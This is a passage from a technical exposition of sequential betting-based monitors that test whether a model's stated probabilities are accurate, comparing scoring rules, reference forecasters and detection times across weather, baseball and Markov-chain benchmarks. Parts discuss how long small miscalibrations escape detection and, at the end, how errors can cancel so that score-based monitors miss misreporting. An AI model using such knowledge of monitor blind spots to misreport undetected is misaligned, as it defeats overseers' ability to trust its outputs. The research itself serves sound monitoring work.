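The average payoff is 1 if the true probability equals the midpoint $m$ between the two forecasts, less than 1 if it is on the forecaster's side of $m$, and more than 1 if it is on the reference's side. For example, if the forecaster says 0.5, the reference says 0.8, and $b=0.8$, then $m=0.65$, and the payoff is 1.23 if the event happens and 0.57 if it doesn't. The average payoff is then 1.10 if the true probability is 0.8 and 0.90 if it is 0.5.

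The same bet can be written with scores, which extends it to other rules:

$$e(y)=1+\lambda\,\frac{S(p,y)-S(r,y)}{|S(p,y^*)-S(r,y^*)|}.$$

Here $y^*$ is the outcome that favours the forecaster, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 to keep the payoff non-negative. Henzi and Ziegel prove that, for a single outcome, a bet must have this form if it gains on average exactly when the forecaster is worse.

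The break-even probability depends on the scoring rule. If the forecaster gives 0.5 and the reference gives 0.8, it is 0.65 for the Brier score, 0.661 for the logarithmic score and 0.638 for the spherical score. If the true probability were 0.655, the reference would be better under the Brier and spherical scores, and the forecaster under the logarithmic score. A monitor can avoid this dependence by testing whether the forecaster is no worse than the reference under every proper rule at once. The forecast $p$ then replaces $m$ in the payoffs, which turns the bet into the rival-probability bet described earlier.

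Wealth grows fastest when $b$ is the true probability, which the monitor doesn't know. In their application, Henzi and Ziegel set $b$ three quarters of the way from the forecaster's probability to the reference's. In their simulations, where the true probability lay between the two forecasts, choosing a $b$ between them worked clearly better than setting $b$ equal to the reference forecast.

For forecasts made several days ahead, the monitor splits the record into series, as described earlier, and averages the wealth across them. When stopping early, it should raise an alarm only if its wealth would stay above the threshold however the bets still open turn out.

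### No worse on average so far

Choe and Ramdas test a looser hypothesis, which lets the forecaster be worse in some rounds if it has been better in others:

$$\Delta_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t E[D_i\mid \text{history before outcome } i]\le 0\quad\text{for every } t.$$

Round-by-round bets no longer work. A forecaster who has built up a lead can be worse than the reference today without violating the hypothesis, so a bet on today's difference need not be fair. Choe and Ramdas use the exponential process from the running-average monitor, applied to the differences:

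$$E_t=\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^t D_i-\psi(\lambda)V_t\Big).$$

$V_t$ is now the sum of the squared gaps between each difference and the mean of the earlier differences. Because $D$ lies between −1 and 1, the range $\sigma$ in $\psi$ is 2 instead of 1.

This is valid because subtracting the true expectation of each $D_i$ from the sum gives a test supermartingale, as before. Under the hypothesis, those expectations add up to zero or less, so $E_t$ is never larger than the test supermartingale, and the probability that $E_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. In practice, $E_t$ is averaged over many values of $\lambda$, as is done for intervals.

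The same calculation gives a confidence sequence for $\Delta_t$. If the whole interval is above zero, the forecaster has been worse than the reference on average so far, and if it is below zero, the forecaster has been better. Lai and colleagues earlier gave an interval for the same average, but theirs is approximate and holds only at a sample size fixed in advance.

In their main example, Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with probabilities derived from online bettors' closing odds for all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. FiveThirtyEight's average Brier loss was higher than that of the odds by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 (95% interval). The evidence against the hypothesis that FiveThirtyEight was no worse than the odds reached 2,979, and 40 is enough for an alarm at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The interval for the difference in loss took about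 10,000 games, roughly four seasons, to settle above zero.

By the lower bound above, FiveThirtyEight's probabilities had a root-mean-square error of at least about 2.5 percentage points relative to the true probabilities given what both forecasters knew. This error is small for so much data. The odds also beat a constant forecast of 0.5, but only by 0.007 to 0.011, because individual baseball games are hard to predict.

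A short series can easily give the opposite ranking. Choe and Ramdas list forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 World Series, including those of an imaginary fan who gives the Washington Nationals a 60% to 80% chance every time. The fan's average Brier loss is 0.274, lower than the 0.295 for the odds and the 0.302 for FiveThirtyEight. The fan did better by luck, in a series where the Nationals won four of the seven games.

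### When the two tests disagree

Choe and Ramdas illustrate the difference with a forecaster who is slightly worse than the reference every seventh day and much better on the other six. For this forecaster, the step-by-step hypothesis is false but the average hypothesis is true.

In a version with probabilities, the chance of rain is 0.5 on Sundays and 0.8 on other days. The forecaster gives 0.8 every day and the reference gives 0.5 every day. The forecaster is behind by 0.09 on Sundays and ahead by 0.09 on other days, so it leads by 0.064 on average. A monitor that bets only on Sundays, with $b=0.5$, would typically raise an alarm after 64 Sundays, whereas any alarm from the test of the average would be a false alarm.

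The step-by-step verdict is the useful one for detecting misalignment in such a case, because the Sunday forecasts are wrong. Choe and Ramdas call it confusing, though, since the forecaster is generally the better of the two.

Henzi and Ziegel compared statistical methods for forecasting rain at four European airports. Each method turns an ensemble, a batch of weather-model runs with slightly different starting conditions, into a probability of rain. The forecaster tested here is a regression model modified to no longer account for the ensemble's spread. The reference is isotonic distributional regression, a general-purpose method with no settings to tune. The table shows the results for forecasts one day ahead, along with Choe and Ramdas's later test of the average on the same data.

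| Airport | Days | Brier loss, regression | Brier loss, reference | Wealth, step-by-step test | Worse on average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 1,703 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 5 billion | Yes |
| Frankfurt | 1,809 | 0.114 | 0.109 | 160 billion | Not established |
| London | 1,128 | 0.139 | 0.135 | 15 | Not established |
| Zurich | 1,621 | 0.110 | 0.104 | 30,000 | Not established |

At Frankfurt, the evidence that the regression was worse on some days is overwhelming, but Choe and Ramdas could not conclude that it was worse on average. This doesn't show that the two methods were equally good, since a conventional test of the average, planned for a single look at the data, gives a $p$-value of 0.02. Their test has to allow for continuous checking and for any pattern of leads and reversals, so it needs a larger gap or a longer record.

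The conclusion about the average can also lose support as more data arrive. At Brussels, Choe and Ramdas found the reference ahead as early as 2012, but the evidence fell below the threshold in late 2012, stayed there until late 2015, and recovered in 2016.

Henzi and Ziegel found a similar disagreement at Brussels when they compared the full regression model with the reduced one. The average losses differed by only 0.001, and a conventional test of the average gave a $p$-value of 0.07, but the step-by-step wealth was about 130. They attribute the discrepancy to the tests' different hypotheses, since even tiny differences add up as evidence against the hypothesis that one method is at least as good as the other every day.

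A monitor can also restrict the step-by-step test to occasions it can identify in advance. The wealth against the reduced model reached 3,703 on 116 days at Brussels when the forecasts of heavy rain were high enough to justify a warning.

A monitor looking for misalignment can test three hypotheses, each of which implies the next: every stated probability is true, the forecaster is no worse than the reference at any step, and the forecaster is no worse on average. Rejecting any of them therefore shows that some forecasts were false. But the weaker hypotheses are harder to reject, as the next table shows for a forecaster who says 0.5 when the truth and the reference are both 0.8. Each monitor in the table makes the best bet of its kind and raises an alarm at 20, and outcomes occur at their true frequencies.

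| Claim under test | Largest true probability it allows | Alarm after about |
|---|---|---|
| Every stated probability is true | 0.5 | 16 outcomes |
| No worse than the reference at any step | 0.65 | 56 outcomes |
| No worse than the reference on average so far | 0.65 on average | 122 outcomes |

Someone who only wants to know whether the forecasts are true should test the first claim, using the reference as a rival probability. The other two tests are for choosing between forecasters. Choe and Ramdas's test is the natural choice when a user must pick one forecaster for general use.

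### The differential alignment monitor

Henzinger and colleagues' second monitor makes the same comparison. It works like the running-average monitor, but it averages score differences and doubles the range $\sigma$. It rates the model better than the reference when the whole interval is below zero, and worse when the whole interval is above zero. In the last example, it would take about 530 outcomes to reach a verdict with the corrected stitched formula.

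They tested it on the eight Markov chains and two corruptions described earlier, with four references:

- The *black box* gives every state of the system the same probability of coming next.
- The *grey box* gives equal probability to the states that can actually come next.
- The *expert* is the average of the grey box and the true probabilities.
- The *environment* is the true system itself.

Each combination had five runs of 1,000 steps. Models with inverted probabilities lost to all four references on every chain, after an average of 29 to 78 steps. Models with added noise had mixed results. The table gives the average number of steps to a verdict and whether the noisy model won or lost.

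| Chain | Environment | Expert | Grey box | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brp(16,2) | Lost, 70.6 | Lost, 72.8 | Won, 175.2 (probably a misprint) | Won, 236.0 |
| Conditional | Undecided | Won, 478.6 | Won, 113.0 | Won, 73.2 |
| Crowds(4,3) | Lost, 105.0 | Lost, 104.6 | Lost, 168.8 | Won, 289.0 |
| Crowds(5,5) | Lost, 99.4 | Lost, 100.8 | Lost, 126.6 | Undecided |
| Die | Undecided | Won, 540.0 | Won, 120.2 | Won, 63.0 |
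| Leader(3,5) | Lost, 84.8 | Lost, 94.8 | Lost, 351.4 | Won, 125.0 |
| Nand(5,2) | Lost, 84.4 | Lost, 79.8 | Lost, 130.8 | Won, 561.6 |
| Quantiles | Undecided | Won, 525.6 | Won, 128.8 | Won, 82.2 |

The size of the chain probably explains much of this pattern. The corruption adds noise to the probability of every state, including states that can't come next. With a dozen states, the true successor still gets most of the probability, but with hundreds, the combined noise outweighs it.

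The experiment used both the Brier and the spherical score, and the paper doesn't specify which one produced these figures, but they appear to come from the Brier score. The Die chain simulates a die with coin tosses and has 13 states, so the black box always has a spherical loss of $-1/\sqrt{13}=-0.277$. No spherical loss exceeds zero, so the inverted model's loss can be at most 0.277 higher than the black box's per step. With $\delta=0.05$, the monitor would need at least 82 steps to detect that gap, but the reported average is 50. On the paper's 0-to-2 Brier scale, the inverted model's loss is about 1.04 higher in most steps, and the monitor can reach a verdict from about the 44th step.

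The win over the grey box on Brp(16,2) looks like a misprint for a loss. The grey box is a better reference than the black box, so a model that beats both should beat the black box sooner, but the printed times show it beating the grey box sooner. The black-box result also implies that the noisy model's loss was about 0.81 per step on the 0-to-2 scale. A grey box that divides its forecast evenly among $k$ possible states has a loss of $1-1/k$, so it would need more than five possible next states to do as badly. Most steps in Brp, a protocol for resending lost messages, have only two or three.

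A result is undecided if no run reached a verdict within 1,000 steps. At $\delta=0.05$, the interval's half-width after 1,000 steps is at least 0.045 on the 0-to-2 scale. On the Die chain, noise worsens the model's score by only about 0.02 per step, so the monitor can't distinguish the model from the true system in that time. The undecided result on Crowds(5,5) occurs instead because noise makes the model's forecasts almost as uninformative as the black box's.

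The absence of a verdict is weak evidence of alignment, even when the reference is the true system. The paper's appendix also tests a model corrupted by raising every probability to the fourth power and rescaling the results, which makes it overconfident. The monitor never reached a verdict between this model and the true system in five runs on each of the eight chains.

### Choosing the reference

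In practice the monitor has no access to the true probabilities, so it needs a substitute. A uniform guess is the easiest to obtain. Scoring worse than a uniform guess is strong evidence against a forecaster, as with the replication model that did worse than always predicting 0.5. Beating it proves little, though, and even a grey box requires knowledge of which outcomes are possible.

An older model is a more demanding reference. Henzi and Ziegel consider their test most suitable for comparing a new method with an established one, where rejection shows that the new method is better in at least some situations. However, two versions of a model may share errors. If both give the same wrong probability, their losses are equal whatever the outcome, so a reference is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the forecaster's.

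Henzinger and colleagues suggest using a reference forecaster that users already trust, even if it is too conservative. Their reference is a simulated expert. On three chains, the noisy model beat this expert but was still misaligned. That result may be enough for a user who only wants to replace the expert, but not for one who needs accurate probabilities.

Markets and crowds are hard to beat because they combine information from many people, but this also makes losing to them harder to interpret. For example, closing odds may reflect an injury announced after the forecaster published its forecast. Choe and Ramdas's comparison remains valid when the two sides have different information, but it then shows only which side forecast better. The losing forecaster may still have used its own information correctly. Recording both forecasts at the same time removes the advantage of later news, but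 not the advantage of private knowledge.

The monitor can avoid this problem by building a reference from the record. In the earlier example of wet and dry spells, the forecaster always forecasts 0.5. A reference that forecasts the past frequency of rain after days like today will soon approach the true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the gap in score will approach 0.09 per day. The reference uses only information that the forecaster could have used, so missing information cannot explain the forecaster's worse score.

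If several references are available, the monitor must not wait to see which one does best before choosing one. It can instead run a separate wealth process for each and average them, as with several betting rules. An alarm at the 5% level requires an average wealth of 20, so with four references, if three of the processes had lost everything, the fourth would have to reach 80.

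## How the scoring rule changes the time to an alarm

A guarantee against false alarms does not determine how soon a true alarm comes. A monitor that never bets satisfies this guarantee but never detects misalignment. To compare useful monitors, we need to know how fast their wealth grows when the forecaster is misaligned.

### The growth rate

Wealth is a product of payoffs, so its logarithm is a sum. If every round has the same forecast, the same true probability $q$ and the same bet, each outcome adds on average

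$$g = q\ln e(1) + (1-q)\ln e(0)$$

to the logarithm of wealth. This is the growth rate. After $t$ outcomes the log wealth is close to $gt$, so the alarm comes after about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{g}$$

outcomes. For $\alpha=0.05$ the numerator is 3.00.

A bet can gain on average and still have a negative growth rate. Kurečka and colleagues give an example in which the tolerance range is 0.65 to 0.85 and the true probability is 0.95. With the bet described earlier, which pays 1.1 if the event happens and 0.4 if it does not, the monitor's money has a growth rate of 0.045 and reaches 20 after about 67 outcomes. Another fair bet pays $1/0.85=1.18$ if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Its average payoff is higher, at 1.12 against 1.065, but the monitor loses all its money the first time the event does not happen.

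### The shortest possible wait

Suppose the forecaster always says $p$, the truth is always $q$, and the monitor knows both. Any bet that averages exactly 1 under the forecast is a rival-probability bet, because we can set $r=p\,e(1)$ and get payoffs of $r/p$ and $(1-r)/(1-p)$. Its growth rate is

$$g = d_{\log}(p,q) - d_{\log}(r,q),$$

where $d_{\log}$ is the divergence of the logarithmic score. The second term is zero at $r=q$ and positive elsewhere. The fastest bet therefore uses the true probability as the rival, and it grows at rate $d_{\log}(p,q)$. Statisticians call the resulting wealth the likelihood ratio, since it is the probability of the record under $q$ divided by its probability under $p$.

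For a forecaster who says 0.9 when the truth is 0.6, the payoffs are 2/3 if the event happens and 4 if it doesn't. The growth rate is

$$0.6\ln\tfrac23 + 0.4\ln 4 = 0.311,$$

which gives a wait of $3.00/0.311 = 9.6$, or about 10 outcomes.

No sound monitor can have a shorter average wait, whether or not it bets. The argument goes back to Abraham Wald's founding work on sequential tests in the 1940s. Let $\tau$ be the time of the first alarm, and assume the monitor is certain to raise one eventually if the truth is $q$. Let $R_t$ be the likelihood ratio after $t$ outcomes.

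1. Each outcome adds $d_{\log}(p,q)$ to $\ln R_t$ on average, so at the alarm $E_q[\ln R_\tau] = d_{\log}(p,q)\,E_q[\tau]$.
2. Dividing by $R_\tau$ converts probabilities under $q$ into probabilities under the forecast. The chance of a false alarm is therefore $E_q[1/R_\tau]$, and soundness requires it to be at most $\alpha$.
3. The logarithm is concave, so $E_q[\ln(1/R_\tau)] \le \ln E_q[1/R_\tau] \le \ln\alpha$. This means that $E_q[\ln R_\tau]$ is at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$.

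Combining the first and third steps gives Wald's bound:

$$E_q[\tau] \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{d_{\log}(p,q)}.$$

The likelihood-ratio monitor nearly attains it. In the example, its average wait is just under 12 outcomes, slightly above the minimum because its wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of reaching it exactly. Individual runs vary widely. Three failures with at most two successes are enough for an alarm, so about 32% of runs end within five outcomes.

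*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) extends the bound to much more general hypotheses. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the ratio of the alarm time to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ can't settle below the reciprocal of the divergence, even in a single run, so very early alarms become rare when the monitor requires strong evidence.

### Why the running-average monitor takes longer

The running-average monitor of Henzinger and colleagues needed 116 outcomes to detect the same error. Wald's bound assumes that the monitor is given in advance the true probability, 0.6, of events forecast at 0.9, whereas the running-average monitor works without this information.

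Testing for both overconfidence and underconfidence delays the alarm only slightly. Splitting $\alpha$ between the two raises the threshold from 20 to 40, which adds $\ln 2/0.311 = 2.2$ outcomes. Not knowing the size of the error delays it more. The earlier pair of bets used $c=1$ and $c=-1$ regardless of the actual error. The growth rate at $c=1$ is 0.167, about half the maximum, and this pair took 23 outcomes to raise an alarm.

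The interval also has to hold for any true probabilities and any score with the stated range. In this example, most of the delay comes from the two terms that guard against large losses not yet seen. Without them, the alarm would come at about the 35th outcome, but the interval would lose its guarantee.

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* gives a second lower bound on the expected delay, for a monitor that must catch errors of every size. For any fixed multiple of $1/d_{\log}$, there are some very small errors for which the expected wait is longer than that multiple.

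### Outcomes that depend on the current state

Wald's argument above assumes the same forecast and the same true probability in every round. In a Markov chain both depend on the current state. Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, prove a lower bound for this case. Let $\pi_i$ be the long-run share of time that the true system spends in state $i$, and let $d_i$ be the logarithmic divergence between the forecast and the truth in that state. Then

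$$E[\tau] \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D} - C, \qquad D=\sum_i \pi_i d_i,$$

where $C$ depends on the system but not on $\alpha$. If the null hypothesis allows a whole set of models, $D$ is the smallest value that any of them gives.

Errors in rarely visited states therefore take a long time to detect. If a forecaster is correct except in a state that the system occupies 10% of the time, where it gives a probability of 0.9 to an event whose true probability is 0.6, $D$ falls to 0.031 and the leading term rises to 96 outcomes.

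The constant $C$ can make the lower bound useless at ordinary error levels. For the forecaster who always says 0.5 when the chance of rain is 0.8 after a wet day and 0.2 after a dry one, $D=0.193$ and the leading term is 15.5, but the paper's general formula gives $C=31$, so the bound is negative. A sharper version of the theorem has a correction that vanishes when the divergence is the same in every state, as it is here, so it gives a bound of 15.5 outcomes.

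Sethi and colleagues also give a test that matches the bound to leading order as $\alpha$ approaches zero. It counts the transitions between states, estimates the true transition probabilities from the counts, and measures how far the nearest admissible model is from these estimates. Its statistic is

$$L_t = \inf_{P}\sum_x N_x\, d_{\log}\big(P_x,\hat Q_x\big),$$

where $N_x$ is the number of visits to state $x$, $\hat Q_x$ the estimated probabilities of what follows, and $P_x$ the model's. With $m$ states, the test raises an alarm when $L_t$ reaches

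$$\ln\frac1\alpha + (m-1)\sum_x \ln\!\Big(e\Big(1+\frac{N_x}{m-1}\Big)\Big).$$

The second term arises because the monitor must learn the transition probabilities from the same data. It becomes negligible beside $\ln(1/\alpha)$ only when $\alpha$ is extremely small. For the forecaster who always says 0.5, with $\alpha=0.05$ and outcomes occurring at their true frequencies, the alarm would come after about 62 days, four times the lower bound.

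The gap widens as the number of states grows. In simulations at $\alpha=0.05$, the mean wait was 666 steps with 32 states, 2,517 with 64 and 9,701 with 128. With 64 states, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised $\ln(1/\alpha)$ by 2.3 and lengthened the wait by about 490 steps. At $\alpha=0.05$, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 3.0, which at the same rate accounts for about 640 of the 2,517 steps. Learning the transition probabilities takes up most of the rest. The test is also much more conservative than it needs to be. In a five-state example, the estimated probability of a false alarm was around $10^{-30}$, against the 5% allowed.

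### Turning a score into a bet

A scoring rule offers a way to learn far fewer numbers. The earlier bet on the excess of the loss over the self-expected score, with its multiplier now written $\lambda$, is

$$e(y) = 1+\lambda\,w(p)\,(y-p),$$

where $w(p)$ is the score's weight, derived earlier. The product $s=\lambda w(p)$ is the monitor's stake on that forecast. A positive stake is a bet that the event happens more often than stated, and a negative stake is a bet that it happens less often.

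If the forecaster always states the same probability, other than 0.5, the choice among the three scores makes no difference. The payoffs are $1+s(1-p)$ and $1-sp$, so the stake is the only thing left to choose. Setting

$$s=\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

turns them into $q/p$ and $(1-q)/(1-p)$, the likelihood-ratio bet. Every rule can reach this stake with a suitable $\lambda$. For a forecast of 0.9 and a truth of 0.6, the stake is −3.33.

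| Score | Weight at 0.9 | $\lambda$ for the fastest bet | Payoff if the event happens | Payoff if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.800 | 4.17 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Logarithmic | −2.197 | 1.52 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Spherical | −0.883 | 3.77 | 0.67 | 4 |

The three monitors would raise an alarm at the same time. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but a smaller $\lambda$ cancels the difference.

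When the forecasts vary, a single $\lambda$ can't cancel the difference between scoring rules at every forecast, so the choice of rule determines how the monitor divides its stakes among them. For example, the monitor's stake on a forecast of 0.95 is 7.3 times its stake on a forecast of 0.6 under the logarithmic score, 4.5 times under the Brier score, and 3.4 times under the spherical score.

### Which division is fastest

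For small errors there is a simple formula for the growth rate. The approximation $\ln(1+x)\approx x-x^2/2$ gives an expected growth in one round of about

$$\lambda w(q-p)-\tfrac12\lambda^2w^2p(1-p),$$

because $(y-p)^2$ averages close to $p(1-p)$ when $q$ is near $p$. Adding over rounds and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives a total growth of

$$\frac{\big(\sum w(q-p)\big)^2}{2\sum w^2p(1-p)}.$$

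This is half the square of the expected value of Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid's $Z_\xi$, with $w$ as the weight. Weights that make the one-look test sensitive therefore also make the betting monitor fast. With the best stake, wealth reaches 20 about when the expected $Z_\xi$ reaches $\sqrt{2\ln20}=2.45$.

To find the best weight, write $v=p(1-p)$ and split each term of the upper sum into $w\sqrt v$ times $(q-p)/\sqrt v$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

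$$\Big(\sum w(q-p)\Big)^2 \le \sum w^2v\,\sum\frac{(q-p)^2}{v},$$

with equality when $w$ is proportional to $(q-p)/v$. The best weight on a forecast is thus proportional to

$$\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)},$$

and the total growth is then $\sum(q-p)^2/(2p(1-p))$. The wait rises with the inverse square of the error. A forecaster who says 0.80 for a true 0.79 can escape even the fastest monitor for about 9,700 outcomes on average.

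Whether a scoring rule has the best weight depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose the forecaster is slightly too extreme on the log-odds scale, so that the true log odds are $k$ times the stated ones, with $k$ just below 1. A small change in log odds changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which gives

$$q-p\approx p(1-p)\,(k-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (1-k)\,p(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

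Dividing by $p(1-p)$ leaves a multiple of $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, the weight of the logarithmic score. The log score is therefore best against this kind of overconfidence and, with a negative $\lambda$, against the matching kind of underconfidence. By the same reasoning, the Brier score is best when $q-p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. On the log-odds scale, this error grows more slowly than the previous one as forecasts approach 0 or 1.

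### Two patterns of error

Take a forecaster who alternates between 0.6 and 0.95, and consider two ways of being wrong.

In the first case, the true log odds are always 0.6 times the stated ones, so events forecast at 0.6 happen 56% of the time and events forecast at 0.95 happen 85%. In the second case, the 0.95 forecasts are correct, but events forecast at 0.6 happen only 45% of the time.

The table gives the approximate number of pairs of outcomes before an alarm at $\alpha=0.05$. It uses the exact growth rate and the best $\lambda$ for each score.

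| Score | Stake at 0.95 relative to 0.6 | Log odds overstated | Only the 0.6 forecasts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 7.3 | 44 pairs | 584 pairs |
| Brier | 4.5 | 48 pairs | 249 pairs |
| Spherical | 3.4 | 52 pairs | 168 pairs |
| Wald's bound | — | 44 pairs | 66 pairs |

When the forecaster overstates the log odds, the order of the scores reverses. Most of the evidence then comes from the 0.95 forecasts, where the logarithmic score concentrates its stake, so its time to an alarm is within one pair of Wald's bound. The other two scores take only slightly longer.

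When only the 0.6 forecasts are wrong, bets on the 0.95 forecasts win nothing in the long run and only add noise, so the ideal monitor doesn't bet on them. Under all three scores, the monitor bets more on the correct forecasts than on the wrong ones. The ratio is largest under the logarithmic score, so the monitor needs 3.5 times as many outcomes with it as with the spherical score. No scoring rule is fastest in general, and a poor match between the rule and the forecaster's errors delays the alarm far more in the second case than in the first.

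These errors are too large for the small-gap formula. For the first pattern it gives 30, 32 and 35 pairs, but no sound monitor can average fewer than 44. The formula uses a variance of 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.95, but failures are almost three times as common as that forecast implies, so the actual spread around it is much greater. For the second pattern the formula's figures of 731, 320 and 211 pairs are too high, because it overstates the loss from the useless bets. It still ranks the scores correctly for both patterns.

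If the pattern is not known in advance, the monitor can run one wealth process for each score and average the three. To raise an alarm, the best of the three then needs at most $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ more log wealth than it would alone. The wait becomes at most about 61 pairs in the first case and 230 in the second, which is modestly longer than with the best score alone but avoids a wait of 584.

### Learning the stake

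All these figures assume that the monitor knows the best $\lambda$, which depends on the unknown truth. It can learn $\lambda$ by averaging over several values. If it starts with equal money on each of $K$ betting rules, the payoff of the whole in round $t$ is

$$e_t(y)=\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{W^{k}_{t-1}}{\sum_j W^{j}_{t-1}}\;e^{k}_t(y),$$

where $W^k_{t-1}$ is the wealth of rule $k$ so far. The monitor needs no separate estimate of the truth.

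Suppose the forecaster says 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6, and the monitor divides its money equally among Brier bets with $\lambda=-1$, 1 and 4. After ten outcomes with four failures, each unit bet with $\lambda=4$ has become 22.4, compared with 5.3 for $\lambda=1$ and about 0.01 for $\lambda=-1$. The $\lambda=4$ bet then holds 81% of the money. If outcomes keep to their true frequencies, the average across the three bets reaches 20 at about the 13th outcome, compared with the 23rd for the earlier pair.

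The mixture of linear monitors, the method that Kurečka and colleagues propose, applies this idea to a larger family of bets. Each rule has a parameter vector $\theta$ and gives outcome $x$ the weight

$$\exp\big(\theta_1\ln p(x)+\theta_2\,p(x)+\theta_3\,p(x)^2\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the stated probability of that outcome. For an exact forecast, the monitor can rescale the weights to add up to 1 and use them as rival probabilities. In the version with a tolerance range, it divides them by the admissible probabilities nearest to them, as measured by the logarithmic divergence.

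For binary forecasts this family has a simple meaning. Since $p^2-(1-p)^2=2p-1$, the rival's log odds are

$$\theta_1\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+(\theta_2+\theta_3)(2p-1).$$

The first term contains the weight on the logarithmic score and the second contains the weight on the Brier score, both with the sign reversed. So the monitor learns a blend of the two scores along with the stake. When the forecaster overstates log odds by the factor above, $\theta=(0.6,0,0)$ gives exactly the likelihood-ratio bet.

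The family also contains the ideal bet for the forecaster that is wrong only when it forecasts 0.6, but the monitor would be unlikely to use it. That bet needs $\theta_1=3.4$ and $\theta_2+\theta_3=-8.0$. The published monitor draws its 300 parameter vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution, and a sum that low is more than five standard deviations below the mean.

The average's log wealth is at most $\ln300=5.7$ below that of the best of the 300 rules. If the best rule's log wealth grows steadily, a monitor using the average therefore takes at most about three times as long to raise an alarm at $\alpha=0.05$ as one that used the best rule from the start.

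For the ideal mixture over all Gaussian parameters, Kurečka and colleagues prove a bound against every possible $\theta$. With $d$ features, each between $-B$ and $B$, the loss in log wealth after $T$ outcomes is at most

$$\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2}+d\ln(1+2BT)+\frac d2.$$

The bound grows only logarithmically, while the wealth of a good rule grows exponentially, so the delay becomes negligible relative to the total wait as $\alpha$ approaches zero. At ordinary values of $\alpha$, the guarantee is weak. With three features, $B=7$ and 1,000 outcomes, it allows a loss of about 30 in log wealth even without the bound's first term, while an alarm at the 5% level needs a log wealth of only 3.0. Experiments are needed to show how well the monitor works in practice.

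### A comparison over 925 cases

Kurečka and colleagues ran such an experiment on simulated systems. Their benchmark has 18 Markov chains with between 4 and almost 19 million states, including the eight chains that Henzinger and colleagues used. They corrupted each chain's model in nine ways, for example by swapping the largest and smallest transition probabilities from each state, and kept an uncorrupted copy. They also used five gridworlds, in which an agent moves around a grid or along a line while a wind that the model omits pushes it in one direction.

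The experiment tested every model in five versions, one exact and four with tolerance ranges of different widths, for a total of 925 cases. In each case, all the monitors processed the same 300 runs of 10,000 steps each, at $\alpha=0.05$.

The three main competitors use different information.

- The *mixture of linear monitors* uses the stated probabilities, with the three features above.
- The *scoring-rule monitor* bets on the spherical score.
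- The *transition-wise monitor* estimates what follows each state separately, and bets on those estimates.

Henzinger and colleagues had published an interval and no betting rule, so the scoring-rule monitor needed some construction. Its starting point is the exponential payoff behind their interval,

$$\exp\big(\lambda(F-\mu)-\kappa(F-\gamma)^2\big),$$

where $F$ is the loss, $\mu$ the self-expected score, $\gamma$ the running mean of past losses and $\kappa$ a constant that depends on $\lambda$ and on the score's range. The experimenters rescaled this payoff to keep it fair under tolerance ranges, and averaged over values of $\lambda$. The last term makes the bet weaker than it has to be. If $\gamma$ equals $\mu$, the inequality used in the running-average proof shows that the simpler bet $1+\lambda(F-\mu)$ never pays less.

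A fourth monitor, the oracle, was given the true probabilities and placed the fastest fair bet in every round. Its results separate runs that were hard to detect from runs that contained too little evidence. The oracle raised an alarm in 210,221 of the 250,500 runs with corrupted models. The table shows how often each of the other monitors failed to raise an alarm within 10,000 steps in those 210,221 runs.

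| Monitor | Runs never detected |
|---|---|
| Mixture of linear monitors | 5.0% |
| Scoring rule (spherical) | 15.8% |
| Transition-wise | 21.5% |

The mixture was also faster, though less decisively. It raised its alarm before the scoring-rule monitor on 35.3% of runs and after it on 11.6%, and most of the rest were ties. It raised its alarm before the transition-wise monitor on 20.4% of runs and after it on 12.0%.

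The transition-wise monitor can in principle detect any mismatch, but it needs many visits to a state to detect one there. It was competitive mainly on small models and models whose states recur often. The version in the table is based on a test that Fields and colleagues published in 2025. The test by Sethi and colleagues is optimal as $\alpha$ approaches zero, but it did worse than the transition-wise monitor and detected nothing in the gridworlds.

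The percentages depend on the mix of cases, because every corruption counts equally no matter how common it would be in practice. The experimenters also designed the winning monitor and adapted the others. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how flexible bets should be than about how quickly scoring rules in general lead to an alarm.

The gridworlds were the hardest cases for scores. Among the 7,220 gridworld runs in which the oracle raised an alarm, the Brier monitor never detected 93% and the spherical monitor never detected 66%. This gap probably comes from how the two monitors scaled and learned their stakes, rather than from the spherical score being better suited to such systems, because the two scores offer the same bets on most moves, up to the size of the stake. Away from corners and obstacles, the model gives the same set of probabilities for every move, and only the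 directions they are assigned to change. On the binary scale, the Brier excess when outcome $r$ occurs is $\sum_i p_i^2-p_r$. The spherical excess is the same quantity divided by $\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$, which is constant across these moves.

Both scores also depend on the outcome's probability but not on its direction, which matters most here. When the experimenters replaced two of the mixture's features with the coordinates of the agent's next position, the modified mixture detected nearly all of the gridworld runs, three times as many as the spherical monitor and almost twice as many as the mixture that used only probabilities.

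## Misreporting that the monitor misses

Score-based monitors did badly in the gridworlds because a score depends on how probable the outcome was, not on which way the agent moved. The simplest gridworld is small enough to work through by hand.

### Errors that cancel

In the line world of Kurečka and colleagues, an agent on a row of cells chooses to step left or right. The model predicts that the step succeeds with probability 0.75 and that otherwise the agent slips the opposite way. In the real system, a wind adds 0.2 to the probability of moving right. A step to the right therefore succeeds with probability 0.95 and a step to the left with probability 0.55, so every forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points.

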